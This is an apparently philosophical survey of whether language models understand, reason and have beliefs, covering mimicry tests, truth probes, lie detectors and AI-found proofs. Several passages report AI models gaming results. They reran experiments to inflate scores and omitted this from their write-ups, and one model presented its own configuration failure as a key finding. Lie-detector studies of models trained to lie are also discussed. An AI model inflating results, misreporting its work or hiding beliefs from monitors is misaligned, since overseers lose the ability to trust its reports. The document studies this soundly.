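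Whether interpolation differs from understanding depends largely on which examples a model treats as near each other. Two trains 200 kilometres apart, approaching each other at 60 and 40 kilometres an hour, meet after 200 / (60 + 40) = 2 hours. Two taps running at 60 and 40 litres an hour fill a 200-litre tank in 2 hours, by the same calculation. The two problems share few words, but a learner that treats them as similar has identified their common structure, which is much of what people mean by understanding a problem. Interpolation is an alternative to understanding only if models rely on superficial similarity. If they do, they should make mistakes when a small change in wording changes the answer.

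### Familiar problems with one detail changed

Researchers have run many tests of this kind. "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" is a well-known trick question, and the answer is neither. If someone changes the question to two kilograms of feathers, the feathers are heavier, but a model that relies on the familiar wording will still say they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems have failed variations of this question.

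Tests of social reasoning gave similar results. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, describe a standard test in which a child learns that a Smarties box contains something else, such as a pencil. The child then has to say what a friend who hasn't seen inside the box will expect to find in it. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the container in a similar test transparent, so that anyone could see the contents. GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person would believe the label.

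These results are good evidence that models of 2023 and 2024 often relied on superficial similarity, but they show little about the models of late 2026, which reason far better. A current model passing the same tests wouldn't settle much either, because the altered questions are now on the web and the model could have learned from them, so researchers need new alterations each time they test.

Success on unfamiliar tasks is more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Reproducing familiar wording can't help much with a game that comes without instructions, though practice on similar games might.

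### Mistakes that people make too

Defenders of the models reply that people also reason badly when the content of a problem misleads them. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. This is invalid because the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

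Another example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Many people choose A and 4. People do better when the rule is that only adults may drink beer and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", even though the logic is the same.

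Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same content effects in language models as in people. The models were more accurate when the logical answer matched common sense, and they tended to be less confident about problems that took people longer.

A model's sensitivity to content doesn't prove that it doesn't reason, because people's reasoning is sensitive to content too. But this similarity is only weak evidence that models do reason. They learned from text written by people with these biases, so mimicry could also explain similar mistakes. The similarity is also limited, since few people who read the question carefully would say that two kilograms of feathers weigh the same as one kilogram of metal.

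### Narrow rules and general ones

Mimicry is hardest to rule out if it means using a large collection of narrow rules, as Othello-GPT seems to do to work out the board. To add 27 and 35, a model might use one rule to estimate that the answer is near 60, and another to find that it ends in 2 because the numbers end in 7 and 5. Together the rules give 62, even if the model has never seen this sum.

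A model that only mimics should make errors where its rules don't apply. In base nine, for example, "27" means two nines and seven, and 27 + 35 is 63. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, but a model whose rules fit only base-ten sums would still answer 62.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that do not. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, but inferring B from A and "if A then B" works the same way whatever A and B are about. If models had only rules tied to particular contents, researchers would not find general procedures inside them.

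They have found at least one. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a transformer on simple programs that assign values to variables. Such a program might contain these lines:

- a = 7
- b = 4
- c = a
- d = c

To find the value of d, the network has to follow the assignments from d to c, from c to a, and from a to 7. Early in training, it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents. It later developed a mechanism that followed the chain whichever variables and values the program used. The researchers confirmed this by changing the network's internal activity.

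This shows that a transformer can learn a general procedure from examples, but that network had only one task to learn. The evidence on models trained on ordinary text is mixed. Another 2025 study found a circuit for syllogisms that worked regardless of content, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override it, especially when logic conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have the rule, along with many associations that interfere with it, and the same may be true of people.

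### Whether statistics are enough

A defender of the mimicry view could accept all this and say that even general procedures operate on statistics, not meanings. The philosopher Lisa Titus argues for a view of this kind in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024). Under her Functioning Criterion, a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help explain its behavior. A model's word vectors carry information about meaning, but she argues that this does not show that the model uses that information.

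One of her examples is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. Linda is single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People tend to say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In 2017 Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three systems of word vectors. A toy version shows how it arises. Suppose that each vector has length 1, and that its two numbers measure how closely a phrase is linked with activism and with banking:

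- Description of Linda: (0.96, 0.28)
- "Feminist": (1, 0)
- "Bank teller": (0, 1)
- "Feminist bank teller", halfway between the two: (0.71, 0.71)

The description of Linda has a match of 0.96 with "feminist", 0.88 with "feminist bank teller" and 0.28 with "bank teller", calculated the same way as the match between "horse" and "pony". So the system makes the same mistake as people simply because "feminist" is closer to the description than "bank teller" is.

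Titus explains the result by saying that descriptions like Linda's occur more often with "feminist" than with "bank teller". A system could register this without being sensitive to what a feminist is. She extends the explanation to ChatGPT and calls it the Statistical Hypothesis. She prefers it because it is simpler. Everyone already agrees that the models track word statistics and that these correlate with meaning, so she sees no need to assume that the models also understand. She thinks there is a better case that other people understand, because they behave like us in many more ways than the models do and have brains like ours, and because each of us knows from introspection how one human mind works.

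Titus's explanation works well for word vectors, but it is less simple for current models than it looks. The probability that a particular proof will follow the statement of an unsolved problem is also a statistic about text, but nobody can estimate it by counting, because the proof hasn't been written. Saying that a model tracks this probability doesn't explain how it does so, and the model may have to represent what the problem is about. Titus accepts that researchers could find evidence of such representations by intervening on a model's internal states, though she did not find an existing study of BERT convincing.

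### "It only predicts the next token"

Titus argues partly from the fact that developers optimised the models to predict words. Other critics rest their whole argument on it. In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan said that someone who gives a model the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of the model's training text. In his view, we should not say the model knows any geography.

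The redescription fallacy confuses what training rewarded with how the trained system works. Natural selection favoured people's ancestors for leaving descendants, but that does not explain how people do algebra. Van Dijk and colleagues reply to Shanahan that a model might treat "of the Netherlands" as a unit that modifies "the capital city", and might use the relation between its vectors for "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". Training rewards neither step directly, but both would help the model predict the next word. Van Dijk and colleagues add that this does not show that models understand anything.

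"Predicting the next token" also describes the form of a model's output. A mathematician typing a proof produces one character at a time, but she is doing more than choosing characters.

Facts about a model's design and training still matter because, as Millière and Buckner point out, they can sometimes show what a model could not have learned or could not compute. For example, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't solve some long problems in a single pass, which produces one token. It can solve more of them by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass.

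### Written reasoning that does not match the answer

Developers now train the leading models to write out such steps before they answer. These reasoning traces improve results, but Millière and Buckner cite 2025 studies in which the validity of the steps was surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer was correct. In some cases, models did better after training on traces that were invalid or made no sense. These findings are evidence against treating the traces as a record of careful thought, though they often look like one, because valid steps in such a record should usually go with right answers.

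A trace can therefore look like reasoning without showing how the model reached its answer. But the steps may still help, for instance by giving the model more passes in which to compute, even when what they say is wrong. The studies give reason to doubt that a trace is a literal record of the model's computation, but they aren't evidence that no reasoning takes place.

Traces sometimes reveal what a model's final write-up leaves out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked two 2026 models to invent a better way of training AI. Both reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, according to the transcripts, both models recognised that this would falsely inflate their results. Their final write-ups contained little or no mention of it.

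### The mathematics of late 2026

A written proof is easier to assess than a reasoning trace because a computer can check it regardless of how the model found it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

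On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. In a plane, an operator that doubles horizontal distances and triples vertical ones moves most points off their original lines through the centre, but it keeps the horizontal axis on itself. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing one that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

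No one had published either proof, so the models could not have looked them up. They also could not have succeeded by writing something that merely resembled a proof, because a checker rejects any proof with even one invalid step.

Blind search would have been hopeless, even with as many attempts as the agents could make. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. But if a proof has 100 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A checker can reject invalid steps, but it can't show which valid steps lead towards the goal. The models must have proposed useful steps far more often than chance would, and a theory of mimicry has to explain how.

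Interpolation could be part of the explanation if the proofs combine known techniques. The source of the central idea in the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Human mathematicians also build on methods they learned from others, however. If "interpolation" includes finding proofs that experts had sought for decades, calling it mimicry doesn't identify anything the models lack.

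### Problems without an agreed answer

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that success in mathematics does not show that AI can do science in general. He distinguishes closed problems, which have fixed rules or agreed data, from open ones, in which scientists still have to decide what counts as data. In the 1980s a program called BACON was said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it started from data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had no such data. Collins accepts that machines can discover things in closed domains that people never could.

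Collins argues that open problems require a community that can invent new language for what it did not foresee. He thinks human intelligence is found in groups rather than individual brains, and that people acquire a group's knowledge by immersion in its language and activities. Language models come close to mimicking membership of such groups, but they work within language the groups already have. Collins concludes that AI cannot make genuine scientific discoveries without being involved with practising scientists.

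Titus objects to mimicry itself, but Collins says that perfect mimics of people would be good enough for him. His argument is therefore a prediction about where machines will fail. The mathematical results are consistent with that prediction, because mathematicians had stated both problems in advance and agreed on what would count as a solution.

The claim about new language is harder to assess. Models can coin names, as GPT-4 did for Robespierre, but a term becomes part of a science only when other scientists adopt it. If Collins requires adoption, a machine with good terms might fail because nobody adopts them.

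Epoch AI's tests of open-ended research fit his prediction better than the proofs do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings. The tests date from November, so they cover models as recent as those behind the mathematical results.

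*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much other models could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The leading models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement.

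The test in which models tried to invent a training method addresses originality more directly. Owen and Bye gave each of two models 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Each model tried to match the gains from a method in a recent paper that neither had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of those gains, apparently by copying earlier methods, and the other achieved none.

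Remembering the paper was not enough to reproduce its result either. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the paper, and Owen and Bye attribute most of the model's higher score to memorisation, but it still didn't match the original result.

These tests are good evidence that current models are much less original in open research than you would expect from their proofs, but weaker evidence that models only mimic. The paper that Owen and Bye chose described a success, and many human researchers trying to invent a new method with the same budget would probably fail to match it. People also reuse old ideas when they lack new ones, and we don't usually conclude that they understand nothing.

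### What post-training and tools contribute

The models that produced these results learned from much more than predicting text. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to its combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. When developers reward correct answers, training reinforces valid proofs whether or not they resemble anything people have written, so "mimicry" is a poor description of that part of training.

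But this also limits how far the proofs support the argument from structure. If models found them because developers had rewarded correct reasoning and given them tools for checking it, the proofs do not show that mastering language was enough to find them. They are better evidence of what a system can become after it has learned language.

Pretraining probably still contributed a great deal, because developers can reward only what a model sometimes does. If a pretrained model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts will yield about 100 successes to reward. If it never succeeds, developers have nothing to reward and must start with easier problems. So some of the ability must come from text, but the final results do not show how much.

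When a model uses tools, it is harder to tell how much of the result to credit to the model. A person who uses a calculator still has to know which sum to do, so using a tool is not a sign of poor understanding. But a proof checker can hide weak reasoning by rejecting thousands of a model's bad attempts before anyone sees them.

### How to find out

Researchers could separate these contributions by giving the same new problems to a base model, to the same model after post-training, and to the post-trained model with tools. They would have to count failed attempts as well as successes. If the base model solved many of the problems, that would be evidence that learning to predict text had taught it to reason. If the model solved many only after post-training, with or without tools, its success would be due largely to the later training.

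To test for superficial interpolation, researchers could write two variations of each problem. One would change the story but keep the structure, for example by replacing trains with taps. The other would keep nearly all the wording but change the answer. A model that relied on wording would do badly on the second variation and often give the old answer, while one that relied on structure would do about equally well on both.

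Testing whether a model relies on narrow rules requires looking inside it. Researchers could find the mechanism a model uses for an inference about animals, disable it, and check whether the model can still make the same inference about prices or invented words. If the model lost the ability in every subject, it had been using a general rule. If it lost only the inference about animals, the narrow-rule explanation would be much more plausible.

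Collins's prediction needs a longer test. Epoch's experiment could be repeated with many discoveries, and with human researchers who had the same information and budget. Models could also work alongside scientists for several years on questions with no agreed method. If a model introduced a concept that the scientists came to rely on because it helped them explain results they could not explain in their old terms, Collins would be wrong about new language.

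## Whether the models have beliefs and other mental states

You can understand the sentence "It is raining in Lisbon" without believing it, wanting it to be true or feeling anything. A language model might likewise understand every sentence it reads and still have no beliefs, desires or experiences, which are much of what people mean by a mind. To believe the sentence, you have to treat it as true, for example by packing an umbrella for a trip to Lisbon. Belief is a good test case because researchers can compare a supposed belief with the facts. Several teams have looked for beliefs inside models.

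### Four conditions for a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who puts the chance of rain at x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 0.7, saying so earns her 79 cents on average, while claiming to be certain of rain earns her 70.

Payment is no use with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like. For the sentence "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation, the conditions come to this:

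- Accuracy: the state marks "The earth orbits the sun" as true and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false, and is usually right about other settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: if the state comes in degrees, the degrees for the two sentences add up to 1. Rewording a sentence makes no difference, and combinations such as "The earth orbits the sun and Paris is in France" also get sensible values.
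- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way when the sentence is about companies or animals.
- Use: the model relies on the state. If researchers switch it from true to false, the model should start making mistakes about the solar system.

A state can meet each condition more or less fully, and even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent. No single condition is enough. For example, a state that marked sentences as "true and easy to check online" would be accurate on almost any list of settled facts. Use is hard to test because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceitful one would write opposite things, though both would do better if they knew the truth.

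Uniformity is the most debatable condition. A model might keep track of truth in one way for astronomy and in another for geography, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. They include the condition because without it, researchers could not read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the right answer. A model that fails the condition may therefore still have beliefs that are just hard to read.

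### Truth probes and the word "not"

An early attempt to read models' beliefs failed on negated statements. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's internal activity as it processed true and false statements, and the probes did well on subjects they hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then added "not" to some of the statements. The table shows how often the probes were right about scientific facts, where 50% is roughly chance.

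| Layer of the network (of 60) | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56th | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52nd | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The training data for the probes in the last column included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but these probes still did only slightly better than guessing. Probes without that extra training scored between 43% and 56% on negated statements about companies.

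A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 17% to 19% on the negated facts. The real probes scored about 40%, so the word did affect their output. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

This doesn't show that the model had no representation of truth. Suppose that a network's vectors contain two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the sentence would be true without any "not", and −1 otherwise:

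- The earth orbits the sun: (1, 1)
- The sun orbits the earth: (−1, −1)
- The earth doesn't orbit the sun: (−1, 1)
- The sun doesn't orbit the earth: (1, −1)

In sentences without "not", the two numbers are always the same, so training a probe on them does not favor the first number over the second. If the probe adds the first number to twice the second, it gets 3 and −3 for the first two sentences and classifies both correctly. For the other two it gets 1 and −1 and misclassifies both, even though the network represents truth perfectly.

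### What newer probes have found

Later probes handle negation better. *Truth is Universal*, a direct response to the earlier failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. The researchers trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on negations of the same facts, using models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. They counted any result better than chance as success, which is a weak standard for attributing beliefs to a model.

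Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026 fit the suggestion. AISI tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. One detector reads the model's written reasoning, one uses its token probabilities, and two are probes. When a prompt had led a model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on 13 models that developers had trained to lie, even though those models' written reasoning confirmed what they were hiding.

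A probe's reading is hard to treat as a belief if the probe can detect what a model believes when the model is prompted to lie but not when it has been trained to lie. A 40-year-old who lies about her age still believes she is 40, whether someone asked her to lie or she has done it for years. The probe may have been detecting signs of prompted lying, or training may have changed how the model stores what it believes.

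How well a probe works also depends on the form of the text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters who deny facts. A probe trained on plain statements of fact could perform poorly on the same sort of claim in a chat. So current probes partly meet the criteria of accuracy and coherence, but the evidence for uniformity is much weaker.

### Asking a model what it believes

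Levinstein and Herrmann object to simply asking a model what it believes, because it doesn't need to consult its internal states to answer. It only has to produce a reply that suits its training. A person who says "I'm about 80% sure" may be reporting a feeling of confidence, but a model could write the same words because people often write them in such conversations. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that models' answers and probes' readings sometimes disagree. Some researchers had called this lying, but Liu and colleagues looked for other explanations.

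Millière and Buckner summarise an argument by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that none of the usual indirect ways of measuring a model's confidence is reliable. One method is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. A user can change a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The model now answers "yes" about 84% of the time, although it has no new evidence.

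Reading the probabilities directly avoids that difficulty but raises another, because they are probabilities of tokens and a belief is about what a sentence means. A model might divide its probability among "yes", "correct" and "that's right", in which case a low probability for "yes" would be weak evidence about its confidence.

Some researchers now think that models have a limited ability to monitor themselves. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work, and it cites an earlier paper on models that monitor and control their own internal activity. Philosophers call a representation of another representation "higher-order". To show that a model's report about its own state is higher-order, researchers would have to change that state without changing the prompt and see whether the report changes to match.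 A report that passed this test would be much better evidence of belief than a fluent answer.

### Answers that change with the prompt

Suppose a model says that the earth orbits the sun when a user asks politely, but denies it when the user sounds annoyed. There is little reason to treat either answer as the model's belief, because a belief that changes with the wording of the question explains very little.

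Changes in a model's answers count against its having beliefs only when they depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. A model told to speak as a medieval astronomer should put the earth at the centre, just as an actor would. Wording can also carry information, which economists have offered as a reason why people's choices often depend on how a question is put.

Models show changes of this kind in their internal states as well as in their answers. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed other sentences before a statement and measured the effect on truth probes. The readings generally responded to supporting and contradicting sentences, as a belief should, but they often responded to irrelevant sentences too. The researchers also shifted a model's representation of a premise along the direction that the probe used, and this changed the reading for the conclusion. The model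 apparently uses these states when it draws inferences, so they resemble beliefs more in how they are used than in how coherent they are.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models have robust internal representations of the world, but that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. For them, the main open question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found the way models play games suggestive but not decisive. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, are more sceptical, arguing that even a model with external memory doesn't sustain coherent goals as a normal agent does.

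Behavioural evidence has since become more favourable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found that models could give fairly accurate and logically consistent answers, though only on the kinds of question it tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set a harder test by inferring a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and asking whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts.

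For example, suppose a model's answers suggest a degree of belief of 0.3 that it will rain. If getting wet means losing 10 points, going without an umbrella loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average. The model should recommend carrying an umbrella if that loses 2 points, but not if it loses 4. If the same degree of belief also predicts the model's forecast, an observer has learned something by ascribing the belief. Smolin and Wilder find that this approach works well for highly capable models, and that predictability generally rises with capability. Their result is the best recent answer to the worry about stability, although it concerns behaviour and doesn't identify a state inside the network.

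In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations consistent with one another. People who notice that two of their beliefs conflict, for example, usually feel some pressure to give one up. A model could give consistent answers only because its training text was consistent, so detecting and repairing conflicts would be better evidence that it has beliefs than consistency alone.

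### The network or the character

One reply to the problem of shifting answers is that the candidate for having beliefs is the character that developers train the model to present, such as Claude, rather than the underlying network. The network can continue a speech by an astronomer or by someone who thinks the earth is flat. Shakespeare similarly wrote both Othello and Iago, and nobody infers that his own beliefs about Desdemona were unstable.

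Developers aim to give their models a stable character. According to a discussion in Daily Nous (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to have a rich character, including a sense of when to be humorous and how far to respect people's autonomy. The discussion also quotes the company's assessment of its Claude 4 models, which reported that Claude had consistent behavioural preferences.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers which of several things would be the mind, if there is one. A matching abstract on Patrick Butlin's PhilPeople profile lists three leading candidates, which are roughly a single running conversation, the character within one conversation, and the character as it recurs across all of a model's conversations. The choice affects how much stability a critic can demand of a model's beliefs. If each conversation contains a separate believer, disagreement between two conversations is no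 more puzzling than disagreement between two people.

One objection is that Claude is a character, and fictional characters don't believe anything. The course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* set out a principle, proposed by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, that explains such cases. Something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. The puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain what a puppet does, and Conan Doyle's explain what Sherlock Holmes does. The principle would rule out mental states in Claude only if someone had beliefs about each thing Claude was going to write. Its developers don't, so the objection works only if the network itself is a kind of author, with beliefs and desires about its characters. A critic who says that nothing in the machine has beliefs therefore can't use this objection.

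The reply doesn't solve the problem of stability. If a user can talk the character out of its view about the earth with a few annoyed messages, the character has no settled belief about it either.

### What it means to ascribe a belief

Some of the disagreement is about the word "belief". The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out how much people gain by treating each other as having beliefs and desires. Van Dijk and colleagues follow him and say that talk of what a model "knows" or "expects" can be just as useful for explaining its mistakes or deciding what to type next. Such talk would be less useful for landing a Mars rover, where engineers need physics.

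Van Dijk and his co-authors think that attributing mental states to a model is justified if it is useful, whether or not those states are real properties of the model. Interpretationists go further and say that the model then really has the beliefs. Van Dijk and his co-authors rely partly on the idea that mental states are hidden from observers, in people as much as in machines. That idea fits models less well, since researchers can read and change every number inside one, even if the numbers are hard to interpret. But their view does explain why scientists might avoid a way of speaking that works well for users, since scientists also want their terms to fit with theories in other fields.

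In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble belief or desire in some respects but need not match the human kind. A model might treat a claim as true throughout one conversation and keep no trace of it afterwards. Researchers could define such a state precisely and study what it explains without first agreeing on whether the model has a mind. This seems the most practical proposal for research, but it deliberately leaves that question open.

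Sceptics reply that ascribing beliefs to a model is a category error, like asking what the number seven weighs. On this view, a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs, which belong to beings such as humans. Seven has no weight because numbers are not physical objects. Sceptics need a comparable reason why machines cannot have beliefs, and saying that machines are not human only repeats the claim.

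Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, as Millière and Buckner report, argue that a model could reach conclusions about bananas only from premises about the word "banana", such as how probable it is in a given sentence. They think that would be terrible reasoning and that a thinker has to be at least minimally rational, so at most a model could think about words. But someone who reads in a newspaper that bananas are getting more expensive doesn't reason from premises about ink, even though the information reaches her through ink. If a model has internal states that represent bananas, information about bananas could reach it through word statistics in the same way.

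### Goals and desires

A system can pursue a goal without wanting anything, and Butlin's work separates the two. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts by contrasting two kinds of training. An image classifier learns to answer "dog" because that answer was correct, and each answer stands alone. A chess program trained by reinforcement learning may learn to give up a bishop because this tends to lead to a win many moves later. Butlin says such a program is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how far an output helps to reach a goal, and he thinks this sensitivity makes it an agent.

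The slides on language agents describe how Butlin later applied this standard. A language model without post-training is a borderline case. A chatbot trained on people's ratings qualifies, though developers have usually rewarded such chatbots for single replies, not whole conversations. A 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues provides a clearer case. It contained 25 characters in a virtual town, each run by a language model with stored memories and a list of goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and collected their suggestions. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents.

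Butlin doubts that language models have desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he comes across. He sees no value in doing it, doesn't want to hear anything, and it serves no other aim of his. He pursues a goal, but it seems wrong to say that he has any reason to. Butlin concludes that a desire has to figure in practical reasoning, in which a system selects actions for how well they serve its aims, and not just cause behaviour. The system also has to acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, for instance by dropping one that keeps frustrating the others.

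The characters in the simulated town fail the second condition because designers wrote their goals. They can reflect on their memories, but not on whether a goal such as throwing a party is worth pursuing. Claude's consistent preferences come closer to meeting it, since they emerged from training, which may have made them fit together. A model would give better evidence of desire if it noticed that two of its aims conflicted, gave one up, and kept to that decision in later tasks.

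Butlin's second condition may be too strict. A smoker can desire a cigarette even if that desire conflicts with everything else she wants. But we may count it as a desire because she has many others. If a system's goals were all like the urge to turn on radios, it would be much less clear that anything mattered to the system.

### Understanding without consciousness

Experience isn't among the conditions for belief. It also isn't part of the theory that understanding lies in a network of inferences, or of theories that define a representation as a state that carries information and guides behaviour. If any of these accounts is right, a system could understand language without being conscious. People also do a good deal of reasoning unconsciously, and someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that the earth orbits the sun.

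Some philosophers disagree. Goldstein and Levinstein mention George Graham and his colleagues, who hold that representation depends on phenomenal properties, the felt qualities of experience. If so, a system that felt nothing would represent nothing, and it is hard to see how such a system could understand anything. Krakauer, whom Millière and Buckner cite, ties representation to conscious, deliberate activities such as planning and imagining. Someone who holds such a view can say that the sleeper counts as a believer only because she can wake up and think about the earth.

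Anyone who holds that understanding language requires experience has to explain what experience adds to a grasp of a word like "mortgage". The claim is more persuasive for "pain" and "red", since someone who had never felt pain would seem to be missing part of what the word means. Experience might therefore be necessary for fully understanding some words but not for understanding language in general.

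Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Leading theories hold that consciousness requires features that models seem to lack, such as feedback loops within the network or a "global workspace" that shares information among specialised parts. Other researchers think that consciousness depends on living bodies, which would rule out any computer. In a survey published in 2024, however, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more.

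### A test for belief

To test for belief, researchers could teach a capable model one new fact, for example that a museum has moved from King Street to Mill Lane. They would look for an internal state that marks "The museum is on Mill Lane" as true and its negation as false. They would check that they could read this state the same way in plain statements, chats and other languages, and when the model had a reason to lie. Then they would reverse the state. If the model had been relying on a belief, its directions to the museum, its advice about buses and the address it put on a letter should all change together.

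The same experiment could help show whether the belief belongs to the network, to the characters it plays, or to neither. Researchers could ask the model to play someone who hasn't heard about the move. If the state still marked the new address as true while the character gave the old one, the belief would more plausibly belong to the network. If the state changed with each character but, within each role, stayed the same when researchers reworded the question or argued against the answer, the belief would more plausibly belong to the characters. If the state changed whenever someone reworded the question, there would be little reason to attribute the belief to either, and researchers would predict the model better by studying how it responds to particular prompts.
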